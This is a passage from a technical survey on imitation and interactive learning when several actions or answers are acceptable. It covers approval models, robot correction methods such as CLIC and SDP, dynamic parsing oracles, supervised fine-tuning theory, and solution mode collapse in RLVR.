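The model also allows more than one action to be good. Suppose the learner in the nine-cell grid chooses at random in the start cell and behaves optimally afterwards. "Up" and "right" then each have an advantage of about 0.36. Once the learner always goes up from the start cell, both have an advantage of 0, while the two moves into walls have −0.73. Praise for both moves therefore fades, but "right" never becomes a mistake. A learner that assumed a fixed standard might take the fading praise to mean that the teacher had lost interest.

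### Letting approval fade gradually

One remedy is to expect approval for actions that are nearly as good as the teacher's favourite. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, assume that a trainer prefers one action in each state and becomes less likely to approve an action the further it is from that one:

P("right") = μ₊ × exp(−d²/2σ²)

Here d is the distance from the preferred action, μ₊ is the probability of approval when d is 0, and σ determines how quickly that probability falls as d increases. If μ₊ is 0.9 and σ is 1, the trainer approves her preferred action 90% of the time, an action one step away 55% of the time, and an action two steps away 12% of the time. The probability of "wrong" rises with distance, and the remaining probability is that of silence. A tolerant trainer has a large σ, so the model can explain her approval of a neighbouring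 action without treating it as an error.

The learner has to estimate σ as well as the trainer's preferred actions. It estimates the actions while holding σ fixed, then adjusts σ to fit how her labels change with distance, and repeats both steps as new labels arrive.

In a test of the method by He and colleagues, 40 people trained a virtual dog to catch rats. A rat appeared at one of six points along an edge, with some points more likely than others, and the dog chose a point to run to. Because the rat's position was random, a poor choice sometimes succeeded and the best choice sometimes failed, which gave trainers good reason to vary their feedback. The researchers report that their method outperformed both I-SABL, which expects approval only for the optimal action, and a standard algorithm that treats labels as reward.

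Graded approval suits a trainer who accepts near misses but not one who accepts two separate alternatives, because He and colleagues also require the optimal action in each state to be unique. If a trainer liked both ends of a row of six points and disliked the middle, a narrow curve centred on one end would make her approval of the other very unlikely. A wide curve would predict approval for the middle as well. In a gridworld, "up" and "right" have no obvious distance between them. A curve with several peaks could represent such a trainer, but the learner would need more labels to fit it.

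### Judging teachers by what their policies achieve

A learner with access to reward can compare how well its teachers' policies work, regardless of whether the teachers agree. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, do this with several oracles that may all be suboptimal. In their algorithm, MAMBA, the learner plays part of an episode and then hands over to a randomly chosen oracle, which plays to the end. The learner uses the rewards that follow to estimate each oracle's value in each state, meaning the return the oracle would get from there. It doesn't need to see the oracle's actions.

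The benchmark for a state is the highest of these values. The learner looks for actions that lead to states where at least one oracle would do well. If two oracles take different but equally good routes, they have the same value and neither loses influence. If each is better in different states, the learner can use each where it is better. Cheng and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the resulting policy is at least as good as every oracle in every state. They also give an example in which two oracles have identical, suboptimal returns but switching between them is optimal.

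Looking one step ahead to the better oracle's value is safer than combining approvals, which let the learner in the five-cell corridor pace forever. If one oracle always walks to the left exit and the other always walks to the right, a learner that looks ahead in this way always leaves by the shortest route.

In four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a four-legged robot run, the oracles were partly trained neural networks of varying quality. Adding oracles that were strictly weaker than the best one could still speed up learning. The benefit shrank in the more complex tasks, where the learner needed more of its limited experience to estimate each oracle's value. These results support judging oracles by value when their quality differs, but the tests weren't designed to compare oracles with different, equally good policies.

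The method also requires a teacher who can take over and finish the task, many times and from whatever state the learner has reached. A program can do this easily, but a person who only presses "right" or "wrong" never produces a return of her own. REPaIR credits her labels with the learner's return instead, so it confuses a good move with a mistake the learner recovered from.

Both methods depend on a reward that includes everything the teacher cares about. In the earlier two-drug example, where the reward measures only survival, REPaIR would eventually reverse a doctor's rejection of the harsher drug, and MAMBA would give her policy the same value as a policy that used that drug. Checking a teacher against reward protects her when she accepts more actions than a reference policy does, but can overrule her when she has good reason to accept fewer.

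## Robot corrections read as sets of acceptable actions

In gridworlds and Pac-Man, the learner picks one of a few separate moves. A robot arm's action is usually a list of numbers, such as the speed of its hand in each direction, and any point between two actions is also an action. A learner can therefore blend two good actions into a third that nobody demonstrated and that fails.

### Averaging two good routes

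Suppose a robot's hand has to get past a post. Half the demonstrators steer left, which counts as −1, and half steer right, which counts as +1. Anything between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the post. The robot learns by behaviour cloning, which means training it to reproduce the demonstrated actions. In the simplest version, regression, it predicts one action per state and minimises the squared error. For a prediction p, the average error is:

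½(p + 1)² + ½(p − 1)² = p² + 1

The error is smallest at p = 0, which steers straight into the post. Either good route has an error of 2, twice as much. If 70% of the demonstrators go right, the best prediction moves to 0.4 and still hits the post. More demonstrations don't help, because the learner already fits the average correctly. In the five-cell corridor, the learner went wrong by combining steps from different plans, but here it averages different plans within a single action.

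Researchers call each separate group of good actions a mode, and they call a state with more than one mode multi-modal. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, tested regression on four simulated navigation tasks with 2 to 16 valid routes. Regression predicted an invalid average route in all four and never succeeded. It also never succeeded on a real surgical robot, where the demonstrations showed two ways of grasping tissue.

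One of the more flexible policies in the tissue test converged to a single grasp during training and still succeeded 85% of the time. The robot could succeed without learning both grasps, as long as it didn't average them. Keeping both is still useful because an obstacle or the robot's joint limits may later rule one out.

### Why a flexible model is only a partial cure

A more flexible model predicts a probability distribution over actions, which can have one peak on the left and another on the right. An energy-based model does this by giving each action a number, its energy, and making low-energy actions more probable:

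π(a | s) = e^(−E(s, a)) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

A diffusion policy instead starts from random noise and refines it in steps until it becomes an action, so different noise can lead to different routes. Both kinds of model usually learn from the same behaviour-cloning loss:

loss = −log π(aʰ | s), where aʰ is the teacher's action.

For an energy-based model, Z is hard to calculate, so Implicit Behavior Cloning, or IBC, compares the teacher's action with a sample of others:

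loss = −log [ e^(−E(aʰ)) / (e^(−E(aʰ)) + the sum of e^(−E(aⱼ)) over the sampled actions) ]

Training lowers the energy of the teacher's action and raises the energy of actions sampled from the learner's current policy, which serve as negative examples. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026) object to this loss in *From Action Labels to Sets* because the sampled actions can include good ones.

Suppose the teacher steers at +1 and the sample contains −1 and 0. If all three actions have the same energy, each has a probability of one third. A training step then lowers the energy of +1 in proportion to 2/3. It raises the energy of −1, the good left-hand route, as much as that of 0, the collision, each in proportion to 1/3.

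If the same batch also contains a demonstration of the left-hand route, with +1 and 0 as negatives, the energy of −1 falls by 1/3 overall and that of 0 rises by 2/3, so both demonstrated routes remain favoured. The loss penalises good actions that nobody demonstrated in that state, such as a slightly wider turn at 1.1, because, as in Advise, support for one action counts against all the others.

A diffusion policy that produces both −1 and +1 will also sometimes produce actions in between if small changes in the noise cause only small changes in the action. Suppose the action rises in a straight line from −1 to +1 as a normally distributed noise value passes through zero, and is constant elsewhere. About 20% of draws hit the post with a slope of 2, and about 2% with a slope of 20. Datres and colleagues prove more generally that a smoother map from noise to actions allows fewer well-separated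 modes to each have a substantial probability.

Their experiments fit this account. A flow policy, which turns noise into actions much as a diffusion policy does, succeeded at least 99% of the time on the tasks with 2 and 4 routes. On the two tasks with 16 routes, it learned nearly all the routes but succeeded only 47% and 41% of the time, and about half of the in-between noise values led to invalid paths. They also calculate that ACT, another imitation learning method, will probably learn only one mode at its default setting.

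A method designed to keep several ways of acting may still use them unequally. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) changes how random noise is paired with demonstrated actions during training. In one task with four valid ways of acting and roughly balanced demonstrations, its policy used the four ways about 44%, 18%, 27% and 11% of the time.

### From one correction to a set

Li and colleagues propose an alternative called CLIC (Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections). A teacher corrects the robot when its action isn't good enough. CLIC treats the correction as evidence that the right action lies somewhere in a region, rather than as the one right action.

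Li and colleagues define the optimal actions in a state, which this report calls acceptable actions, as all those the teacher would not judge suboptimal. The state is unimodal if these actions form one connected region and multi-modal if they form two or more separate regions. A unimodal state can therefore have infinitely many acceptable actions. In the post example, if the teacher accepts anything from 0.5 to 1.5 on either side, there are two regions.

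The teacher can give an absolute correction, by taking control and showing the robot what to do, or a relative correction, which gives only a direction, such as "further right". For a relative correction, CLIC adds a small step in that direction (0.2 in the experiments) to the robot's action and records the result as the teacher's action.

CLIC then builds a desired set that contains the teacher's action and excludes the robot's. It has two ways of doing this:

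| Variant | Desired set | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| CLIC-Circular | A ball centred on the teacher's action. Its radius is (1 − ε) times the distance between the robot's action and the teacher's. | Absolute corrections |
| CLIC-Half | Approximately a cone that opens in the direction of the correction. ε determines where it starts, and α how wide it opens. | Absolute or relative corrections |

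Suppose the robot steers at 0 and the teacher takes over and steers at 1. With ε = 0.5, the ball covers every action from 0.5 to 1.5. As the robot improves, its actions get closer to the teacher's, so new corrections produce smaller balls.

If the teacher says only "further right", the recorded action is 0.2. Behaviour cloning would treat this as an exact target, although that action still hits the post. If the robot later learned to steer at 0.8, the old target would pull it back towards 0.2. In one dimension, CLIC's cone is every action beyond a starting point, which is 0.06 if ε = 0.3. This set includes some actions that hit the post, but it also includes every good action on the right, so the old correction does not conflict with steering at 0.8.

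In a unimodal state, each further correction narrows the region to the part that overlaps with the new set. If the robot later steers at 1.4 and the teacher corrects it to 1, the new ball runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and lies inside the first, so the overlap is also 0.8 to 1.2. Li and colleagues prove that the overlap eventually contains only optimal actions under three conditions: the policy keeps sampling actions from the remaining overlap, the teacher has some chance of correcting any bad action, and each set contains at least one optimal action.

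These conditions are harder to meet with a tolerant teacher than they look. If she accepts everything from 0.5 to 1.5, she might correct the robot from 0.2 to 0.6 once and from 2 to 1.4 another time. The balls around these corrections run from 0.4 to 0.8 and from 1.1 to 1.7. Each contains acceptable actions, but they don't overlap, so no action is left for the policy. The proof requires an optimal action that lies in all the sets.

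### Training a policy on the sets

Intersection also fails when the corrections point to different routes. A ball from 0.5 to 1.5 has nothing in common with one from −1.5 to −0.5. CLIC avoids the problem in practice because it doesn't store an intersection. It stores the corrections and trains the policy on batches of them, using a target distribution for each:

target(a) is proportional to P(a is in the set) × π(a | s)

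Here π is the current policy. P falls smoothly from 1 to 0 around the edge of the set, to allow for errors in the correction. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the policy, which is zero when they match.

Suppose the current policy gives equal probability to steering at −1, 0, 0.9 and 1, and the teacher corrects the robot from 0 to 1. Behaviour cloning's target gives 1 a probability of 100%. If CLIC treats the ball from 0.5 to 1.5 as acceptable, its target gives about 50% each to 0.9 and 1. Training with CLIC therefore makes 0.9 more likely, whereas IBC's loss would make it less likely if it were used as a negative example.

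Multiplying by the current policy keeps each update small, which matters because a set can contain bad actions. When Li and colleagues instead gave equal weight to every sampled action in the set, the robot did much worse.

In the same example, the target for −1 is almost zero. CLIC accepts actions near the teacher's, but a correction to the right still counts against the left-hand route. The policy keeps both routes only if the data contain corrections toward each. If five corrections point right and one points left, and their sets don't overlap, the loss is smallest when the policy goes right 5/6 of the time and left 1/6. After the same split, Equation 2 in Advise gives the less-approved action almost no probability.

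A tolerant teacher may never give the corrections that CLIC needs to learn the left-hand route. When the robot goes left, she is content and doesn't intervene, so CLIC records nothing. When it heads for the post, she may always steer it to the right out of habit. CLIC can then lose the left-hand route, although she accepted it every time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CLIC ignores what the robot does when the teacher gives no feedback, and suggest adding evaluative feedback to reinforce good behaviour. Saying "good" when the robot goes left would be enough to record that the route was acceptable.

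### Tests with accurate and imperfect corrections

Li and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, fitting a square nut over a peg, moving a can to a bin, and lifting an object with two arms. They trained each method for 160 episodes and repeated each run three times. The table gives the average success rate over the four tasks, calculated from the individual task scores because several of the published averages don't match them.

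| Method | Accurate | Random noise | Direction wrong by 45° | Relative corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIC-Half | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| CLIC-Circular | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| IBC | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| PVP | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

PVP learns from comparisons, requiring only that the teacher's action rank above the robot's. Li and colleagues attribute its poor results to how little information these comparisons give about the many other available actions.

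Treating corrections as sets of acceptable actions gave a large advantage over Diffusion Policy when the corrections were noisy, but no clear advantage when they were accurate. A variant of Diffusion Policy designed for corrupted data averaged 0.80 with random noise and 0.71 with wrong directions, even though it had access to the correct actions.

CLIC-Circular failed completely with relative corrections because its ball of acceptable actions was too small. With a step of 0.2 and ε = 0.5, the radius is only 0.1, which excludes good actions further along. A set of the wrong shape can therefore work as badly as a single target.

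The experimenters also tested partial feedback on the two-armed task by having the teacher correct only one arm at a time. CLIC-Half succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 92% for CLIC-Circular and 90% for Diffusion Policy. Behaviour cloning copies the whole recorded action, including whatever the uncorrected arm was doing.

The experimenters chose the set sizes to suit the feedback, with a 30° cone for accurate corrections and a 100° cone for noisy ones. A user who doesn't know how noisy the teacher is can't do that. But in the nut-and-peg task, success with accurate corrections fell only when the cone was wider than 120°, and success with 45° errors fell only when it was narrower than 90°, so a cone of about 100° would have worked in both cases.

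The settings for CLIC-Circular are more puzzling. Li and colleagues list ε = 1 for noisy feedback, which would shrink the ball to a single point and leave only its soft edge. This may be a misprint. If it is not, that variant's good scores with noise provide little evidence about the value of large sets.

The simulated teacher is a bigger limitation for studying tolerance. It is a scripted expert that checks the robot's action at every second step and corrects it if it differs from the script's own action by more than 0.2. Unless the script varies its route, this teacher accepts only one policy, within a small margin. The simulations therefore test whether reading corrections as sets of acceptable actions helps when corrections are imprecise, but not whether it helps when a teacher accepts distinct alternatives.

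The real-robot tests used a human teacher. In the hardest test, the robot had to push a T-shaped object into a U-shaped one, and could move either one first. From ten difficult starting positions, CLIC-Half succeeded 80% of the time, Diffusion Policy 30% and IBC 10%. The experimenters trained the other two on data collected while teaching CLIC, which might have favoured CLIC. But CLIC did about as well when they trained it from scratch on the same stored data, so its advantage didn't come from learning live.

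A robot also learned from CLIC to catch a swinging ball, a task too fast for a person to demonstrate, and to pour marbles from a bottle. It eventually caught the ball within two attempts every time, and poured successfully 90% of the time. These tests didn't compare CLIC with other methods, and they used a simpler version of it that predicts only one mode.

### Whether a set costs more corrections

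In the simulations, learning from sets was not noticeably slower than learning from exact targets, although a correct exact target gives the learner more information than a region does and could in principle speed up learning. With accurate corrections, CLIC-Half needed about 31,000 time steps on average to reach 90% of its final success rate, CLIC-Circular 34,000 and Diffusion Policy 33,000. CLIC-Circular was slower than Diffusion Policy at the nut-and-peg task (56,000 steps against 48,000) but much faster at the two-armed lift (13,000 against 23,000).

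Time steps are an imperfect measure of the teacher's work. A robot that makes few mistakes can run for a long time with few corrections, so two methods with equal training times may have required different numbers of corrections.

*Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a more informative comparison because it gives two methods the same corrections. Its method, SDP, combines CLIC's sets with a diffusion policy that plans a short sequence of actions at a time. Each action in the sequence has its own ball around the teacher's action. The current policy generates a new sequence by refining noise, and after every refinement SDP replaces any action outside its ball with the teacher's. The policy then trains on the resulting sequence. SDP and ordinary Diffusion Policy use the same network and differ only in these training targets.

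For the T-and-U task, the experimenters trained SDP and Diffusion Policy on the same 50 demonstrations and 40 episodes of corrections. SDP succeeded from 35 of 40 difficult starting positions, and Diffusion Policy from 23. From positions of medium difficulty, SDP succeeded 39 times and Diffusion Policy 35. The teacher had been correcting SDP's mistakes, which might have made the data more useful to SDP. But in a simulated task, Diffusion Policy also learned better from data collected with SDP than from data collected with its own policy, probably because SDP had explored more widely around the teacher's route.

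Learning from sets with these methods did not require more corrections, but it did take more computing, since generating the sequences took about 38% of SDP's training time.

The older methods also ranked differently in the new simulations. The robots now worked from camera images, and Diffusion Policy planned sequences of actions while CLIC still chose one at a time.

| Method | Success with accurate corrections | Success with noisy corrections |
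|---|---|---|
| SDP | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| CLIC | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| IBC | 0.56 | 0.29 |

CLIC had matched Diffusion Policy with accurate corrections and far outperformed it with noisy ones, but now it did worse in both conditions. Its large lead in the earlier tests therefore depended on the set-up. The sets helped more consistently. CLIC beat IBC, the other energy-based method, and SDP beat Diffusion Policy, both by wider margins when corrections were noisy. When Li, Chen and colleagues shrank SDP's ball-shaped sets almost to points, it performed similarly to Diffusion Policy, as expected if the sets caused its advantage.

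### Do several modes explain the success of diffusion policies?

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) dispute the common explanation that diffusion policies succeed because they can represent several good actions. They compared flow policies with regression on 28 common robot-learning benchmarks, using the same network architecture for both, whereas earlier comparisons had often given regression a weaker one. The two did about equally well on most tasks, and flow policies had a clear advantage only on a few that required high precision, such as inserting one part into another.

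They then looked for separate modes in the flow policies themselves. They chose states where two actions should be equally good, such as one where the robot could push a T-shaped block from either side. For each state, they drew many actions from the policy and found a single cluster every time. With the T-shaped block, all the planned paths went to the same side.

Next they replaced the sampled action with the average of 64 samples. Averaging would cause a collision in the post example, but in their tests it lowered success only from 0.97 to 0.95 on the block-pushing task, from 0.99 to 0.97 in a simulated kitchen, and from 0.80 to 0.76 on a tool-hanging task. So the policies can't have relied on widely separated modes in many of the states that mattered.

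A third test is less conclusive. Pan and colleagues collected new demonstrations from a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, so the data could not contain two different actions for one state. The flow policy still did better than regression, with a success rate of 0.72 against 0.64, but the gap was only 8 points, compared with 20 on the original human demonstrations (0.78 against 0.58). Pan and colleagues rightly conclude that multi-modality can't explain the whole gap, but it might explain part of it. Other differences between people and a program, such as pauses and unsteady movements, might also explain part of it.

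Their explanation is that flow policies benefit from producing an action in several steps, with training at each step and some added noise. To test this, they built a policy with only two steps and no randomness when it acts. It can't represent two modes because its loss leads it toward an average action. It still performed about as well as the flow policies.

Pan and colleagues agree that regression chooses an action between the two demonstrated ones when the data contain two actions for the same state. They argue that this seldom happens, because robots' observations are so detailed that two demonstrations rarely pass through nearly identical states. If one demonstrator goes left and another goes right from a slightly different position, regression can learn which action goes with which position. In the simulated kitchen, where people did the subtasks in different orders, regression reproduced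 about as much variety as the flow policy.

Datres and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the standard benchmarks by grouping similar states and counting the clusters, or modes, of actions that followed. Looking 30 steps ahead, they estimated an average of 1.01 modes per state for the block-pushing task, 1.23 for the kitchen and 1.03 for LIBERO, a collection of manipulation tasks. Regression was competitive on these benchmarks but never succeeded on the tissue-grasping data, where the estimate was 2.27, a little above the true number of two.

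The average number of modes per state can be near one even when some states have several. If a task has two good routes in 3% of its states and one elsewhere, the average is 1.03, but a robot that crashes where there are two routes still fails. *MARS Policy* (2026) argues that a robot needs the capacity for several modes only in certain phases of a task. Pan and colleagues' test of symmetrical states is some evidence that the average didn't conceal states with several modes in the three tasks they examined.

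Other kinds of robot may need this capacity more often. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) sorted states and actions into ten clusters each and checked how often similar states led to similar actions. Demonstrations of picking up and pushing objects with an arm were more uniform than those of rotating an object in a robotic hand or of walking. The measure is crude because it can't distinguish several good actions from inconsistent ones.

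The two sides disagree less than their main claims suggest. Regression fails when a robot is shown two incompatible actions for the same situation, but the popular benchmarks contain few such situations, even the block-pushing task that Li and colleagues list as multi-modal. These benchmarks are therefore poor tests of whether a method can learn from people who accept several actions. Datres and colleagues leave open whether large collections of real-robot demonstrations are equally uniform, and Pan and colleagues leave open how often several modes appear when one policy learns many tasks.

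## One reference answer where many are correct

Robot benchmarks seldom contain states with several separate good actions, but most language tasks have many correct outputs. A question can have several true answers, each of which can be worded in many ways, and the training data often contain only one of these outputs. A language model chooses among separate words, so it doesn't have to average two good answers the way regression averages two good robot actions. It can still learn to treat the one answer it saw as the only right one.

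### Two ways to build the same tree

Parsing researchers worked on this problem before large language models existed. A dependency parser links each word to the word it depends on, called its head, and labels the link. In "He wrote her a letter", "wrote" is the head of "He", "her" and "letter", and "letter" is the head of "a". The links form a tree. Annotators supply the correct tree for each training sentence, but not the steps for building it.

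*A Dynamic Oracle for Arc-Eager Dependency Parsing* (Goldberg and Nivre, 2012) studies a parser that reads from left to right and keeps a stack of words that it may still need. It has four actions. "Shift" puts the next word on the stack, "reduce" removes the top word, and "left-arc" and "right-arc" link the top word with the next one. Once the parser has linked "her" to "wrote", it no longer needs "her" and can remove it either immediately or after dealing with "a". Both orders produce the same tree.

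During training, an oracle works out the right actions from the correct tree. The usual static oracle produces one sequence of actions per tree, and it picks "shift" wherever both "shift" and "reduce" would work. Like the single-path teacher in the gridworlds, it is reliable only on the sequence it produces. Suppose the parser mistakenly shifts "her" without linking it to "wrote". If the parser then follows the static oracle's rules, its finished tree lacks three of the correct links, even though it could still have built a tree that lacks only one.

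Goldberg and Nivre's dynamic oracle instead gives each action a cost:

cost of an action = correct links missing from the best tree still possible after it − correct links missing from the best tree possible before it

The dynamic oracle accepts every action with a cost of zero. After "her" in the correct sequence, "shift" and "reduce" both have zero cost, while linking "a" to "her" has a cost of 1 because "a" can then no longer depend on "letter". After the mistaken shift, the link from "wrote" to "her" is lost whatever the parser does next, so it isn't included in the cost of later actions. The oracle is an all-policy teacher that can evaluate any action in any state.

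At each training step, the parser scores the available actions using its current weights, w. If the action with the highest score costs nothing, the weights stay the same. Otherwise they change as follows:

w ← w + (features of the highest-scoring correct action) − (features of the action the parser chose)

Suppose the scores after "her" are 3 for "reduce", 2 for "shift" and 1 for "right-arc". A static oracle would push the parser toward "shift", but the dynamic oracle makes no correction because "reduce" is also correct. If "right-arc" had scored 4, both oracles would correct the parser, but the dynamic one would push it toward "reduce", the correct action with the higher score. The parser therefore learns whichever correct sequence is easiest to learn.

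### How much accuracy the parsers gained

Goldberg and Nivre trained one parser with the static oracle and two with the dynamic one. One of the two followed only correct actions during training. The other also explored mistakes. From the third pass through the data, it followed its own choice 90% of the time, even when it was wrong, and learned the best action from wherever it ended up. The table gives the percentage of words with the correct head and label, averaged over the individual test scores.

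| Training | 11 English test sets | 10 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Static oracle | 78.62 | 74.33 |
| Dynamic oracle, correct actions only | 78.85 | 74.42 |
| Dynamic oracle, with exploration of mistakes | 79.71 | 75.84 |

Accepting every correct sequence added only 0.23 points in English and 0.09 across the ten languages, where five scores rose and five fell. Most of the gain came from exploring mistakes, which required the dynamic oracle because a static oracle is not reliable after a mistake.

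A later comparison, *Training Deterministic Parsers with Non-Deterministic Oracles* (Goldberg and Nivre, 2013), supports this reading. It extends the method to two other parsing systems and averages five runs for each setting. One of these systems, easy-first, already had an oracle that accepted every correct order, so the new training added only the exploration of mistakes. The percentage of words with the correct head still rose by about 0.5 points on average. *Training with Exploration Improves a Greedy Stack LSTM Parser* (Ballesteros, Goldberg and colleagues, 2016) applies dynamic oracles to a neural network parser.

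### What supervised fine-tuning rewards

A parsing oracle can identify every correct action because it has the finished tree. For most questions people ask a language model, nobody can list every correct answer. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on questions paired with demonstrated answers. They make those answers as probable as possible (maximum likelihood) by minimising the average behaviour-cloning loss, −log π(demonstrated answer | question).

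Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the data contain A 90 times and B 10 times. The table compares four models.

| Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of a wrong answer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Infinite |

The loss is lowest when the model copies the demonstrator's frequencies. A model that always gives A is always right, but its loss is infinite because it assigns B zero probability. A model that is wrong 10% of the time has a lower loss than one that is always right but gives B only 1% of the time.

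Copying the frequencies is therefore a stricter goal than answering correctly, because a perfect copy of a demonstrator who is always right is also always right, but a model can be always right without copying anyone. On this one question, copying does no harm, and it keeps B available, which Equation 2 in Advise does not.

Copying becomes much harder when the model has to answer questions that aren't in its data. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example in which every answer to every question is correct, so a learner needs no data to be right. But if the demonstrator has an arbitrary favourite answer to each question, and there are infinitely many questions, no amount of data will reveal all her favourites.

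### When maximum likelihood fails

Joshi and colleagues model correctness with a reward function, which gives each answer to each question a score. In the simplest case, the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They assume that the true reward function belongs to a known, finite set, R. The demonstrator can choose among the correct answers in any way.

The usual theory instead assumes that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known list. Maximum likelihood then works well if the list is short, but even one marking scheme can allow many policies. Suppose there are ten questions with two correct answers each, and for each question a demonstrator always gives one, always gives the other, or gives each equally often. That makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible policies. Joshi and colleagues argue that it is more natural to model what makes a maths solution correct than how particular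 students write theirs.

They give two constructions in which maximum likelihood fails under their assumption. In one, the learner answers yes-or-no questions. A strict scheme accepts only "no", and a lenient scheme accepts both answers. The strict scheme is the true one, so every demonstration is "no". The learner can use any policy that one of the schemes always marks correct, and it picks one that maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations.

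The learner has to answer "no" to questions in the data. But the likelihood doesn't depend on its answers to other questions, so a policy that answers "yes" to every new question also maximises the likelihood. With 1,000 demonstrations and 100,000 equally common questions, that policy is right at most 1% of the time. A policy that always answers "no" has the same likelihood, so maximum likelihood doesn't favour either policy.

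In the other construction, maximum likelihood does favour the bad policy. There is one question, and the learner can choose between two policies, one for each marking scheme. Each policy picks uniformly at random from the answers its scheme accepts. For example, the wrong scheme accepts 100 answers and the true one 101, with only one in common. The demonstrator always gives that shared answer. It has probability 1/100 under the wrong scheme's policy and 1/101 under the true scheme's, so maximum likelihood selects the wrong policy. That policy is right only 1% of the time, and more demonstrations don't help.

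This failure depends on restricting the learner to two policies. A learner that could repeat the demonstrated answer would have a likelihood of 1 and always be right.

### A learner that lets marking schemes vote

Joshi and colleagues' alternative keeps a weight for every marking scheme in the list, starting at 1. When every demonstration is correct, it handles each question in three steps:

1. It gives the answer with the greatest total weight among the schemes that accept it.
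2. It sees a demonstration and sets the weight of every scheme that rejects the demonstrated answer to zero.
3. It doubles the weight of every scheme that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's own.

The learner never finds out whether its answer was correct, so the doubling gives more influence to the schemes under which it was wrong, in case they are right.

This rule limits the number of mistakes. The learner's answer had at least as much support as any other, including the demonstrated one. The schemes that gain weight therefore add no more than the zeroed schemes lose, and the total weight never rises above its starting value, |R|, the number of schemes. The true scheme never loses weight, and its weight doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes it has weight 2^M, which can't exceed |R|, so:

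M ≤ log₂ |R|

With a list of 1,024 possible schemes, the learner makes at most ten mistakes, no matter how many answers each question has. A learner that uses the same vote without the doubling can make hundreds of mistakes on some lists of that size.

In both constructions where maximum likelihood fails, this learner answers correctly from the start, because it gives the one answer that both schemes accept. In the example with A and B, suppose the possible schemes are "only A", "only B" and "both". The first demonstration of A rules out "only B", and the first demonstration of B rules out "only A". The other 98 demonstrations rule out nothing more, because the learner takes any demonstrated answer to be acceptable and ignores how often it appears.

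To turn this into a guarantee about new questions, Joshi and colleagues run a gentler version of the update over m demonstrations and then answer each new question with the weights from a randomly chosen point in the run. If every demonstration is correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

shortfall in accuracy ≤ (16 log |R| + 12 log(2/δ)) / m

With 1,024 schemes and base-2 logarithms, about 4,500 demonstrations guarantee at least 95% accuracy with 95% confidence. If the demonstrator sometimes gives worse answers, the learner can still approach her average performance, but the bound shrinks more slowly, roughly as 1/√m.

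### From the theorem to deployed models

The theorems don't show that supervised fine-tuning fails in deployed language models. Their constructions use policy classes chosen to expose a weakness, and a real model's earlier training may steer it away from absurd answers to new questions. There is no obvious reason for a model trained on a thousand "no" answers to switch to "yes" on the next question, even though the likelihood of its training data doesn't rule that out.

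The theorems also don't provide a practical replacement. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a straightforward implementation must store a weight for every scheme, which takes memory exponential in the number of parameters. They leave open which reward class to use for a language model and how to use its earlier training.

The bound is also too loose at that scale. By their estimate, log |R| is at most 32 times the number of parameters for 32-bit parameters. For a marking scheme with a billion parameters, the bound guarantees nothing below about 500 billion demonstrations.

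Joshi and colleagues also aim for one good answer, so nothing requires their basic learner to keep giving both A and B. They also analyse a version that may give k answers and succeeds if any of them is correct. It chooses each answer to satisfy schemes that the earlier ones didn't, and makes at most log |R| / log(k + 1) mistakes. With 1,024 schemes and three answers, the limit is five mistakes instead of ten.

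### A checker that accepts every correct answer

For some tasks, a program can check any answer, for example by running code against tests. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, the model generates its own answers and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) states the objective for a question as the total probability of all correct answers:

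J = sum of π(y | question) over every correct answer y

In the example, splits of 90/10, 50/50 and 100/0 between A and B all give J = 1. The checker is an all-policy teacher, and unlike maximum likelihood it doesn't reward copying anyone's frequencies. But it also doesn't penalize the model for dropping B.

Training can still favour A, because the model receives rewards only for the answers it generates. Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.3, B 0.1 and wrong answers 0.6. It generates A three times as often as B, so the reward for A totals three times as much. If the model has a separate adjustable score for each answer, one gradient step of size 1 raises the ratio of A to B from 3 to about 3.4, and A appears even more often in the next round.

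d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, describe this feedback loop and prove, for an idealised model, that one solution ends up dominating. As a solution becomes rare, both its chance of appearing and its expected effect on training approach zero, so it is unlikely to recover. Advise produced a similar result through its assumption of a single correct action, whereas here the cause is unequal practice.

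### Measuring the range of correct solutions

The number of different correct answers in a sample is a poor measure of diversity, because it can rise simply when the model becomes more accurate. d'Aliberti and colleagues instead calculate the probability that two correct responses contain different solutions:

diversity = 1 − sum of q², where q is each solution's share of the correct responses

A 50/50 split between A and B has a diversity of 0.5, a 90/10 split has 0.18, and a model that always gives A has 0.

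The ModeBench benchmark has five kinds of task: colouring graphs, reaching a target number by arithmetic, writing Python code, solving algebra problems and planning under constraints. Its checker reports which solution a response contains and whether it is correct, so rewording a solution doesn't count as a new one.

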